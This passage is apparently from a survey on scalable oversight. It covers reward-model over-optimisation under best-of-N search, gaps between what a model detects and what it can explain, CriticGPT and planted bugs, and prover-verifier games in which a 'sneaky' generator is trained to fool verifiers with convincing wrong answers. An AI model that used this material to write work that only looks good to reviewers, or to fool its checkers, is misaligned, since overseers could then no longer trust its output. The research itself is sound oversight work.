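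To compare searches of different sizes, researchers measure how far the selection moves the output away from what the generator would normally write. Rank the generator's possible outputs by score, and let u be the share that score lower than a given output. For best-of-N to return that output, the other N − 1 samples all have to score lower, so selection makes the output N·u^(N−1) times as likely as before. The average logarithm of this ratio, over the outputs that best-of-N returns, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The average of log u for the best of N samples is −1/N, so the divergence is

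log N + (N − 1)(−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N.

With natural logarithms, the formula gives a divergence of 1.8 for N = 16, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000. Each doubling of N adds only about 0.7. The derivation assumes that no two samples tie, so *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats the formula as an upper bound. For example, a generator that always wrote the same answer would have a divergence of zero at any N.

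Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this measure to study *over-optimisation*, in which a checker's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human, and its score counted as true quality. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used them to pick the best of N answers, and looked up the large model's score for each pick. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain in true quality followed

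R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the small reward model. Quality rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and is back where it started at d = α/β. That is twice the d of the peak, and so four times the divergence. If quality peaked at N = 16, for example, a search with N of about 4,200 would do no better than taking one sample at random. The researchers chose this curve using searches of up to 1,000 samples, and then it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

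They link the two parameters to two different kinds of error. If the score is the true quality plus independent noise, selection favours lucky noise as well as quality. When both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in score is real, so the score overestimates quality but true quality still rises. They attribute falls in true quality mainly to the second kind of error, which occurs on answers unlike those the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a wide search will find answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the damage. Surprisingly, true quality peaked at almost the same divergence for a larger generator as for a smaller one.

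A model stood in for the human, so the experiment can't show the errors that humans would make. It measures how well a small discriminator matches a large one. The curve may look quite different when a person who reads critiques gives the scores.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds the same general pattern but different details, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the human to train smaller models of up to 4 billion parameters. Performance grows roughly as the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the divergence exceeds the logarithm, more search brings no further gain. Doubling the useful divergence then requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million, which is far more than anyone could afford to have experts label.

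Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, look for the cause of the fall in the scores themselves. Best-of-N succeeds when the best-scoring correct sample beats the best-scoring flawed one. At small N this mostly depends on the averages, and correct solutions usually score higher on average. At large N it depends on the extremes. If the scores of flawed solutions are more spread out, some flawed solution eventually gets the top score. For normally distributed scores with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and wrong solutions, the flawed ones catch up at around

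N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

Let the means differ by 1 and the correct scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, the crossover comes at about 270,000 samples. At 1.3 it comes at about 260, and at 1.5 at about 7. So a modest difference in spread, which few developers would think to measure, decides whether a search of a thousand samples is safe. (The formula is an approximation and ignores p. Fewer correct samples would bring the crossover forward.)

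To see which case holds in practice, Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers to each problem with six reward models near the top of a recent ranking. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had a wider spread. With more samples, accuracy sometimes rose slowly, sometimes levelled off and sometimes fell. But accuracy keeps rising towards 100% if the scores of correct answers have the wider spread, or the same spread and a higher mean.

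Researchers usually test a discriminator by showing it pairs of solutions and counting how often it picks the better one. This measures average performance, which can improve while performance on extreme cases gets worse. The same can happen when they test a critic on ordinary flawed samples.

### More convincing proposals than good ones

A more pessimistic argument is that flawed work will be selected simply because there is so much more of it. This argument came up in a 2022 online discussion, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, about Leike's plan to build an AI system just capable enough to help people find better alignment techniques. Humans would have to evaluate the system's research proposals.

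One participant illustrated the problem with numbers. Of all texts 10,000 bits long, perhaps 2^200 are alignment proposals that a human reviewer would find promising, and only 2^100 of those would work. A random promising proposal then has one chance in 2^100 of working. Selecting harder for promising appearance can't improve those odds, because the reviewer already finds all of these proposals promising. Another participant argued more generally that, in a huge space of documents, each further demanding requirement exponentially shrinks the number that qualify, so documents that look good and are good must be far rarer than documents that look good.

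Christiano replied that this applies equally to human authors. Most of the persuasive documents a person could write are wrong, yet people do write good papers. He added that the argument reaches the same conclusion however clever the reviewer is, which suggests that it leaves out what matters. He would rather ask how hard it is to delegate work to capable but unscrupulous people. He thought that fooling the reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work when the review is short, but he expected good work to become easier quite quickly in a long review where equally well-informed critics point out holes.

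The other side answered that people can trust their own reasoning as well as its result, and can explain it to others in a way that is hard to fake. An AI system's reasoning might be so unlike ours that it would find faking a human-looking argument easier than following one. Someone else said that the number of persuasive proposals should shrink as reviewers get more time, and guessed that there would be 2^300 in a training loop, 2^200 after a month of Christiano's thinking and 2^150 after five years. Nobody had any evidence for these numbers, but if they were right, there would still be 2^50 persuasive proposals for every good one after five years.

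Christiano is right that counting documents isn't enough, because the acceptance formula depends on how often the generator writes each kind. The uniform count describes a generator that picks texts at random, whereas a model trained on human research writes something closer to what researchers write. If 1% of its proposals work and the reviewer accepts 5% of those that don't, about 15% of accepted proposals work, which is bad but far above 2^−100. The reviewer's ability also matters again, through f.

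Best-of-N also makes no output more than N times as likely as it was under the generator, because the ratio N·u^(N−1) is never more than N. If one proposal in a million is a convincing fake, the best of 1,000 samples will be such a fake at most 0.1% of the time, however highly the reviewer scores it. The counting argument is therefore weak when the search is modest and the generator rarely writes convincing fakes.

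The argument has more force against training, where this limit doesn't apply. Each update starts from the model that the previous update produced, and Gao and colleagues found that divergence from the original model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. With enough training on a reviewer's approval, kinds of proposals that the original model almost never wrote could become common, including proposals that mislead the reviewer.

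Leike agreed in the same discussion that people would eventually find it very difficult to tell good AI-written proposals from ones that only look good, and he hoped AI assistance would help the reviewer. He added that rejecting bad proposals matters much more than accepting every good one, because compute can make up for the good ones a reviewer rejects. The formula supports this. With p at 1%, if a checker rejects half of the correct solutions but accepts only one flawed solution in 10,000, about 98% of the solutions it accepts would be correct, and it would need about 200 samples per acceptance. But it would have to catch nearly all of the hard flaws that survived eight critiques.

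## Flaws a model can detect but cannot explain to a human

If a model can tell that a solution is flawed but can't describe the flaw well enough for a person to confirm it, assisted evaluation will miss that flaw. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens, using models far weaker than today's.

### Eight critiques and a hidden flaw

Their main task was to summarise one aspect of a short text. In one example, the narrator of a story praises a quiet king who does all the work himself. The model's summary set the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the setting is a video game, since the king turns out to be Steve from Minecraft. The researchers trained one model to imitate human examples of writing summaries, judging whether a summary had flaws, and writing critiques. Because the same model did all three, a poor critique couldn't be due to a critic less capable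 than the generator.

To test whether the critiques helped people, the experiment used three summaries for each question: one by the model, one written honestly by a person, and one by the same person with a deliberately hidden flaw. Reviewers listed every flaw they could find, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques. Each of the six resulting conditions had a different reviewer.

Reviewers found a flaw in 54% of the model's own summaries when working alone and in 78% with help. They also rated the summaries lower with help, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Most of the additional flaws were minor, often a missing detail, but reviewers also found more serious ones. In an earlier trial, reviewers listed more flaws when given more critiques, averaging 0.74 per summary with none, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight.

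Reviewers with critiques might have reported more flaws only because they accepted bad critiques. The misleading summaries help test this, because their writers knew which flaw they had hidden. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% with them. The writers judged 73% of the unassisted reviewers' objections valid, and 71% of the assisted reviewers', so the critiques didn't make people noticeably more gullible. But reviewers with eight critiques still missed more than half of the hidden flaws, and this experiment can't show how many of those the model had detected.

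### One scale for three abilities

Writing a summary, scoring it and explaining its flaws are hard to compare directly. Saunders and colleagues compared them by the quality of the summary that each ability leads to:

- For the generator, take one sample at random.
- For the discriminator, draw N samples and keep the one it scores best.
- For the critic, draw N samples, get a critique of each, have a person judge how severe each critique is, and keep the sample with the least severe valid critique.

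Since all N samples answer the same question, the discriminator gets no credit for merely recognising hard questions.

The *generator–discriminator gap* is how much better the discriminator's pick is than a random sample. A positive gap means the model can detect which of its own outputs are poor. The *generator–critic gap* is how much better the critic's pick is than a random sample, and shows how much a person could improve the output by reading critiques. The *critic–discriminator gap* is how much better the discriminator's pick is than the critic's, and is an estimate of what the model detects but can't explain.

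Most of the paper's results use N = 2, as does this example. Suppose answers are either right or wrong and the generator is right half the time. Selection can help only when a pair contains one right and one wrong answer, which happens half the time. If the discriminator picks the right answer in 90% of these mixed pairs, its picks are right 70% of the time overall. Now suppose the critic has a detection rate of 60% and the person accepts only real flaws. When the critique misses the flaw, the person guesses at random, so they pick the right answer in 80% of mixed pairs and 65% of the time overall. The gap is then 20 percentage points between the generator and the discriminator, 15 between the generator and the person using critiques, and 5 between that person and the discriminator.

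In general, if the generator is right with probability p, the discriminator is right in a share q of mixed pairs, and the critic's detection rate is d, then

critic–discriminator gap = p(1 − p)(2q − 1 − d).

To match a discriminator that is right in 90% of mixed pairs, the critic needs a detection rate of 80%. In the formula, the gap also shrinks when mixed pairs are rare, so a small gap can be misleading. With the same discriminator and critic, the gap falls from five points to less than one on a problem that the generator solves 5% of the time.

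### How search overtakes the critic

Saunders and colleagues remark that the generator–discriminator gap is "computational in nature". The generator can reach the discriminator's level by drawing more samples and keeping those the discriminator prefers. This takes compute but no new ability. The extra sampling doesn't help the critic explain flaws it couldn't explain before.

A critic can therefore be more accurate than the generator alone but less accurate than the generator when it uses a discriminator to search. In the example, the critic's picks are right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for the generator alone and 70% for the generator with the discriminator's help.

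With two samples, the critic would still be useful after the discriminator's selection. The discriminator picks a wrong answer for 30% of problems, including the 25% where both answers are wrong. In those cases, it may have detected the flaw but had nothing better to choose. With sixteen samples, all of them are wrong in only one of 65,536 problems, so almost every wrong answer the discriminator selects is one it scored above a right answer. If the critic can only explain flaws that the discriminator detects, it will rarely help a human judge such an answer. A critic that misses different flaws than the discriminator does would be more useful.

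The same problem arises in training on people's assisted judgments. In an appendix labelled highly speculative, Saunders and colleagues consider a task that people can judge only with the help of critiques. Suppose the model sometimes produces good solutions but can't explain what is wrong with some of the worse ones. People then reward those flawed solutions as much as the good ones, so training has no reason to favour the good ones. Further optimisation produces work that looks good to people but isn't, a form of over-optimisation. To prevent this, they argue, the critic should be at least as good as the generator. They describe matching the discriminator as a more ambitious goal, but if search can raise the generator to the discriminator's level, the critic needs to reach that level too.

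Training on the discriminator's score without explanations could avoid the problem, but a discriminator learns from human labels, so it will approve the `startswith()` function if the reviewers do. A critic might still point out the flaw to the reviewers. The appendix makes this argument about an undiscovered security vulnerability. It adds that people have little insight into how a system trained only on outcomes will behave on new tasks.

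### What the gaps looked like in 2022

The researchers also measured the gaps on four tasks for which a program could check every answer and critique.

| Task | What a critique has to name | Which did better |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Any flaw, as judged by a person | Discriminator |
| Satisfiability | A bracket that the proposed values leave false | Discriminator |
| Adding six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Critic |
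| Alphabetising words | A missing or extra word, or two words in the wrong order | Critic |
| Reading comprehension | A wrongly answered question and its correct answer | Critic |

The critic wins partly because of how the test works. When the model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629, the critic has to say that the 5 in the hundred-thousands place should be a 4. If it objects to a correct sum, the checking program rejects the objection, so the critic loses nothing by guessing. The discriminator gets no such help. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the critic would lose its lead if the model had to judge its own critiques, but they didn't test this. They also point out that the advantage is real when a human does the checking. This holds as long as the human can check objections reliably, which is easier for a digit than for a summary. When people compared two critiques of the same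 summary, they agreed on the better one only about 75% of the time.

For summaries, the discriminator's lead over the critic stayed about the same as models grew. Larger models wrote better critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries had fewer flaws, but their discriminators also improved. The critics may still have caught up somewhat. Reviewers found no flaws in under 15% of the weakest model's summaries and over 30% of the strongest model's. If p, the share of flawless summaries, is our measure of quality, p(1 − p) rises from about 0.13 to 0.21, so a constant gap would mean that the underlying difference between discriminator and critic had shrunk by about 40%.

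Part of the discriminator's lead may also come from cues that nobody could turn into a critique. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise a writer's style and guess that this writer tends to make mistakes. Its scores would then be right more often than chance, even though it had not detected any particular flaw.

Using critiques to choose from more summaries soon stopped helping. Best-of-4 gave better summaries than best-of-2, but best-of-8 may have been worse than best-of-4, though the results were noisy. The verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained for school mathematics kept improving results up to about 400 samples. People chose better summaries when they saw eight critiques of each one than when they saw only the critique the model rated most helpful, but they still chose less well than the discriminator.

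In another test, the model had to tell honest summaries from misleading ones without a person's help. The researchers sampled N critiques of each summary, and the model gave each critique a helpfulness score, its own estimate of whether the critique was valid and useful. They used the highest score as a sign that the summary was flawed. Accuracy rose with N, then appeared to level off below the discriminator's. The researchers think the helpfulness score may favour nitpicking. In one sample, all five critiques of a summary of a politician's views on human rights concerned the misspelling of "principles" as "principals", and the highest score among them was 0.73.

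These results come from a task that takes people about ten minutes at most, which leaves little room for a critic to help. The critic learned only through supervised training, so it was unlikely to raise an objection that its human teachers wouldn't have thought of. Summary quality was measured by the opinion of reviewers who missed 73% of the hidden flaws when working alone.

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) calls reducing the critic–discriminator gap an important priority. Leike later sounded less concerned in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, calling the gap "surprisingly small" and saying that his team had since struggled to produce a clear example of it, either in toy tasks or in a code dataset made for the purpose. He takes this as a sign that models are quite good at telling people what is wrong with their work, though he finds it worrying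 that the gap doesn't shrink with model size. Failing to find a gap in toy tasks is weak evidence about harder work, because flaws in toy tasks usually have short explanations.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Recent studies mostly use a simpler measure. They ask a model for a verdict and a reason, then count how often the reason is wrong when the verdict is right.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reject invalid proofs for the same reasons experts do, using 888 model-written proofs in university mathematics that experts had checked step by step. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for reasons that matched the experts'. Across eleven models, the rejection rate fell by an average of 12.3 points when the reasons also had to match.

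Much of this drop probably comes from invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 rejected by luck. It also rejected 21% of the *valid* proofs, nearly always because it mistook something harmless for an error. If it makes this mistake equally often on invalid proofs whose real flaw it missed, that would account for about 9 of the 18 points it lost. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected under 4% of valid proofs and lost only 3 points. It was still a worse critic despite the smaller drop, because it rejected only 38% of the invalid proofs.

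Results for code depend on how strictly the researchers grade the explanation. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that when models correctly rejected a program, they named the right category of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, but described its symptoms correctly in over 90%. Reviewers often need only the symptom. Someone who learns that the function opens `/safedir_old/passwords.txt` can confirm the failure without knowing what kind of bug caused it. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) instead tested whether the explanation identified the specific change that had broken the program. On benchmark programs with planted bugs, it did in 99.5% of 3,643 correct rejections, which leaves almost no gap between detecting a flaw and explaining it.

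The gap between detecting flaws and explaining them was larger in *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tested reviews of hardware designs. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, flagged 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explained only 41%. Weak reviewers catch many bugs by rejecting most of what they see. Stronger models also sometimes flagged a faulty module without identifying the fault. GPT-5.4 flagged a module with a faulty reset, but its explanation blamed a legal piece of code and never mentioned the reset.

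Wrong reasons also matter when a model's verdicts train another model. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied models that compare two answers and explain which is better. On one benchmark, two such judges picked the better answer 74.1% and 74.7% of the time, but gave wrong reasons for 40% and 59% of their correct picks. The researchers used each judge to train a copy of the same small model. The reward rose for both copies, but only the one trained by the first judge kept improving, while the other's performance on outside tests collapsed. We would expect this from Saunders and colleagues' argument, although two judges can differ in many other ways.

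The same study found that more capable models gave wrong reasons less often, ranging from 45% for a small Qwen model to 12% for GPT-5 with reasoning. This is more encouraging than the flat trend of 2022. However, Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged which explanations matched them, so the results may be biased towards models that reason like Gemini.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used reasons from human experts and got a less flattering result. Even the best of 19 models gave only about 40% of the experts' reasons. In one example, a user wants advertisements for a product called Tips, in at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both preferred the right set. The o3 model pointed out that the other set broke the limit and never named the product. The o3-mini model praised the emoji in the better set and its heading, which promised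 "Under 100 Characters". A person who read only o3-mini's reasons would have learned nothing about the real faults. (Models could list only five reasons each, and some of the unmatched ones may have been valid points that the experts left out.)

### Training a critic on its reasons

Training on verdicts alone can make explanations worse. When Lai and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter judge this way, its share of wrong reasons rose from 40% to 47%. When they rewarded it only if both the verdict and the reason were right, the share fell to 29%.

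Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeekMath-V2* how a model can detect flaws it cannot explain. They rewarded their proof checker for giving a proof the same score as an expert, so it could earn full reward on a flawed proof even if it invented the flaws. They added a second model to check whether the flaws the checker named were real and justified its score. The second model's rating of the explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the checker's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the second model also provided the reward, so some of the rise may be over-optimisation.

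Kong and colleagues ran a test that doesn't have this weakness. They trained one proof checker on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and reasons, then compared only their verdicts. The checker trained with reasons rejected 72% of invalid proofs, compared with 67% for the other, and did no worse on valid ones. The test used only 94 proofs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but there was no sign that learning to explain flaws made the checker worse at detecting them.

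Most of these studies used a model to decide whether an explanation was good, but Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) also asked people in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. Nineteen students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 84% of the time when they saw only the answer and 81% when they also saw the generator's justification. The study is small and tested justifications for answers rather than critiques of them, but it suggests that people can't rely on the generator's own explanation to expose its errors.

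When the judges were models, more accurate generators didn't write justifications that made their errors easier to spot, and preference training could make them harder to spot. When judges had been fooled by one small model's wrong answer without seeing its justification, reading the justification changed their minds 72% of the time before preference training and 60% after it. Rewriting the justification in a different style didn't help, but comparing it with other samples for the same problem did, because disagreements between them pointed to possible errors.

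### Errors that show only inside the model

Researchers can also look for undisclosed knowledge in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They train a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether the model's reasoning is correct. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that when comparing a wrong piece of reasoning with a correct one, a probe rated the wrong one as more suspect 95% of the time, compared with 67% for the model's stated confidence and 50% for guessing.

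This gap looks much larger than the one between discriminator and critic, but part of it may not come from detecting flaws. The probe already reached 79% after the first step of reasoning, before any error had appeared in the text, so at that point it can only be predicting that the model will go wrong, perhaps because the problem is hard. Best-of-N comparisons avoid this by comparing answers to the same question. When the researchers tried to repair wrong reasoning by inserting activations from correct reasoning, the output became incoherent. A reviewer could use the signal to decide when to look more closely, but not to locate the flaw.

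Planted errors give clearer evidence because the researcher knows when they appear. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected planted errors almost perfectly in five models, but the models' stated confidence poorly indicated whether an error was present. Asking the models to reason step by step widened the gap between the two.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the reasoning of several open models. On school mathematics problems, the DeepSeek-R1 models left the error uncorrected throughout their reasoning and still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, openly recovered from 43% of the errors in the same problems and from 82% in harder ones.

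The researchers checked that the models hadn't memorised the answers, and found that the behaviour continued when they hid the original question. They then isolated a direction in the activations associated with these silent recoveries. Strengthening it made the models better at identifying mistakes, which suggests that at least some of the undisclosed knowledge can be turned into critiques.

Silent recovery was much rarer when the models made their own mistakes. The smallest R1 model reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning on 17.5% of the unaltered problems, and its final answer was right in only about one in nine of those cases. A model may detect an error that someone else inserts into otherwise sound reasoning far more easily than one that was plausible enough for it to produce itself.

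## The cost of building flawed solutions that pass for good ones

A critic needs good solutions to train on as well as flawed ones, or it can get a perfect score by objecting to every solution. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Critique to Verify* that a checker trained on too many wrong solutions tended to label every solution wrong.

The most useful training data for a critic is pairs of similar-looking solutions to the same problem, one good and one flawed. If the flawed solutions all came from hard problems, the critic could learn to recognise hard problems instead of flaws. When two versions of the `/safedir` function differ only in whether they use `startswith()` or `commonpath`, the critic can distinguish them only by learning to recognise the flaw.

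### What one example costs

Suppose one sample in 1,000 is flawed and passes the current checker, so each such example takes an average of 1,000 samples. An expert then has to find it among the good solutions that also passed. If p is the generator's success rate, a the share of correct solutions that the checker accepts, and r the share of all samples that are flawed and accepted, the expert reads on average

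1 + pa/r

solutions for each flawed one. The table gives the results for a = 90%.

| Generator's success rate | Readings per example if r is 1 in 1,000 | Readings per example if r is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 91 |
| 10% | 91 | 901 |
| 50% | 451 | 4,501 |

The expert's time is therefore most productive on problems that the generator almost never solves. Reviewers in the CriticGPT project spent a median of about 50 minutes on a short piece of code. At that speed, ten reviews take a working day and 451 take more than nine working weeks.

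If a test suite or a known answer can supply the label, the only remaining cost is compute. For a short function, that cost is small. For mathematical results like the ones OpenAI posted in October 2026, at $100 or more each, a thousand samples would cost at least $100,000.

In the right-hand column, the checker is ten times better at rejecting flawed solutions, so the developer needs ten times as many samples for each example and about ten times as many readings. Training on the examples is supposed to improve the checker, so each success means the next example takes more samples and readings. If every round of training halves r, an example takes 2,000 samples after one round and about a million after ten.

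Training on ordinary flawed samples would save money, but it would give the critic almost no extra reward for finding the flaws that get past the checker, which are the only ones left after the checker has filtered the solutions. If half of all samples are flawed, then 10,000 flawed samples include only about 20 that would pass the checker. A critic that misses the flaws in those 20 and names every other flaw still earns 99.8% of the available reward.

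### Planting flaws by hand

A person can edit a flaw into a good solution instead of searching for a flawed one. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) recommends such *targeted perturbations* for measuring whether a critic helps. An editor introduces a flaw into a model's response to a real request. A judge then sees either the original or the edited version, chosen at random, and tries to find the flaw with or without a critic. The method requires knowing only that the edit made the response worse, not how good the original was, so it works even on tasks where no one can supply a correct answer.

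Leike suggests keeping only difficult flaws by discarding those that unaided people find. This filter adds few edits. Unaided reviewers found 27% of the hidden flaws in Saunders and colleagues' summaries, and at that rate an editor would need about 1.4 edits for each flaw that survives, compared with 1,000 samples.

A member of Leike's audience objected that a judge might detect the edit instead of the flaw, since editing also changes a text's style and a model could learn to spot that. Leike agreed that removing such cues could be difficult. He told Filan that he would ultimately prefer models to plant the flaws, because this gives "a more honest distribution" of what AI systems would do. A person could confirm that the edited version is worse by checking the model's stated reason.

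To train CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues asked contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had caught it in code review. In one example, a function should return n separate empty lists. The contractor changes `[[] for _ in range(n)]` to `[[]] * n`, which returns the same list n times, so adding an item to one list adds it to all of them.

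The contractors also ran an existing critic on each edited answer three times, and were supposed to submit the bug only if the critic missed it at least once. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. The researchers replaced the critic with a newer one twice during the project, so the contractors had to write bugs that the newer critic would sometimes miss.

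This is still a lenient test. A bug that the critic detects with probability d passes with probability 1 − d³, which is 88% when d is 50% and 27% when d is 90%. Flaws that survive a long search, like those with a 1% detection rate in the earlier example, are much harder to detect.

After planting a bug, the contractor ranked their own description of it against three model-written critiques. They also rated whether each critique named the planted bug, missed any other serious problem, invented a problem or raised a trivial one. Knowing the bug made the critiques easier to judge, and contractors agreed with each other more often than when they compared critiques of unedited code. The researchers then used these rankings to train the critic with RLHF.

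The token counts that McAleese and colleagues report imply about 7,300 edited answers and 5,700 unedited ones. If one sampled answer in 1,000 had a flaw, finding 7,300 flaws would have taken 7.3 million answers. That is about 2.9 billion tokens, which would cost $29,000 at $10 per million. But even if experts read just ten answers for each flaw, they would have spent about 61,000 hours picking out the flawed ones. For short programs, planting flaws by hand therefore mostly saves expert time.

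Critics trained only on unedited answers, without planted bugs, did far worse on both planted and natural bugs. GPT-4 graded this comparison instead of the contractors. The researchers suspect that the contractors' ratings were too inconsistent without a known bug to look for. If so, the planted bugs helped mainly by making the ratings more reliable, and natural flaws with good labels might have worked as well or better.

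### What CriticGPT achieved

CriticGPT also searches over its own critiques, using a method called Force Sampling Beam Search. The search makes the model start by quoting a piece of the code, then samples four continuations. The reward model scores them, and the best two go through to the next round, where the search makes each one quote another piece of code and samples four continuations of each. Four rounds produce 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques. The search returns the one with the highest value of

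reward score + c × number of quoted passages.

A larger c favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more false or trivial objections. The standard setting gives about four comments per critique.

On code with planted bugs, CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs than human contractors did, and contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The researchers attribute the contractors' lower catch rate mainly to their shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They estimate that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch planted bugs as well as the trained critic did, even when the critic ran without search.

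The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and 24% of these reviews found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% were rated similarly low. The comparison slightly favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

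In the human-and-critic teams, contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, often deleting comments and less often adding their own. The teams' critiques were much more thorough than those of contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. The contractors' edits improved accuracy, so the teams reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone, though still more than unaided contractors. No search setting gave CriticGPT alone as good a balance between thoroughness and accuracy as the teams achieved.

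Invented bugs were still common. In one published critique of an encryption program, at least one comment describes a bug that doesn't exist. One comment says the program imports its library under the wrong name, and another says it fails to check an authentication tag. A reviewer who doesn't know the library would struggle to tell which to believe.

CriticGPT did less well on natural bugs, where contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. These were real model errors, but relatively easy ones, because a ChatGPT rater had already noticed a clear fault in each answer and marked it down. The planted bugs were more severe and harder to catch, but people had chosen them. Neither set includes model errors that people overlook, which are the most important ones for a critic to find.

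Training on planted bugs also affected which natural bugs the critic reported. Without the search, CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted ones, and it could be less comprehensive on natural bugs than ChatGPT that hadn't been trained on planted bugs. This could become a bigger problem if, as *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts, AI agents make errors that don't resemble human mistakes, because programmers who plant bugs are likely to think of the kind that programmers make. Leike also concedes that it is hard to make planted flaws natural.

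McAleese and colleagues tried using naturally occurring flaws in a small experiment on competitive programming problems. They chose problems that ChatGPT could rarely solve, sampled many solutions, and used a test suite to pair a passing solution with a failing one. Contractors saw both solutions, with or without one critique of each, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. They did worse on harder problems, which left plenty of room for a critic to help.

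The contractors did slightly better on average with critiques, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Leike's verdict on whether critiques improve human accuracy was "a resounding maybe". The researchers suspect the critiques didn't help more because far more compute had gone into finding the solutions than into writing the critiques. This is plausible, but the critic was also an early version without the search, and most of its training data consisted of bugs planted by hand in everyday code. Any of these could explain the result, and the experiment didn't vary them separately.

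### Training a model to write convincing errors

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a generator to produce the flawed solutions itself. They gave a large model school mathematics problems and one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that a much smaller verifier scored as convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earned reward for convincing solutions with a wrong answer. In each round, they trained a new verifier on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from the earlier rounds, then trained the generator against it.

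The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. An early one, to a problem about lemonade sales, rambles about the seller's relatives and never calculates anything sensible. In a later problem, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, at $50 for a gallon that covers 400. The solution adds up the rooms correctly but then divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. The remaining steps follow correctly from that mistake, rounding up to four gallons and arriving at $100 per person. The correct answer is three gallons, or $75 each.

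The verifiers became harder to fool. After the first round, no sneaky generator learned to fool a verifier a hundredth of its size within 8,000 training steps. People given a minute per problem misjudged more of the sneaky solutions from later rounds than from earlier ones. But this result comes from a pilot with ten reviewers who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it.

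These verifiers are discriminators, but Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the sneaky generator could also insert flaws for critics to find, which would replace the contractors' editing. Someone would still have to describe each flaw, because checking a solution against a known answer can reveal that it is wrong but not where.

The method also needs problems with known answers and a new reinforcement-learning run every round. Matching solutions can be scarce even on easy problems. For about a third of the problems in each round, the 128 samples were all correct or all wrong. The researchers drew up to 2,560 samples per problem to compare verifiers on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions.

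A model trained to produce errors may make different errors from a model trying to be right. When the reward put correctness (or incorrectness, for the sneaky role) ahead of being convincing, the two roles quickly developed distinct styles. A verifier could then learn to recognise the sneaky style instead of the mistakes, as Leike's audience member had feared. The main version of the reward reduced this problem, and by its last round a small model could hardly tell the roles apart.

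In another variant, the generator was assigned no role and earned reward only for convincing the verifier. Its errors should be more like those in solutions selected by best-of-N, since both arise from pursuing a high score. Training on them also made the verifiers more robust, but the same flawed pilot found no significant change in how well people judged the solutions.

### Using extra checks to label hard cases

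Shao and colleagues train a proof checker on errors that a generator makes while trying to write correct proofs. Experts first scored model-written proofs of competition problems as 0, 0.5 or 1. As the generator improved, it wrote flawed proofs that the checker could miss in a single attempt. The checker needs these examples, but experts take longer to find the errors as the proofs get harder.

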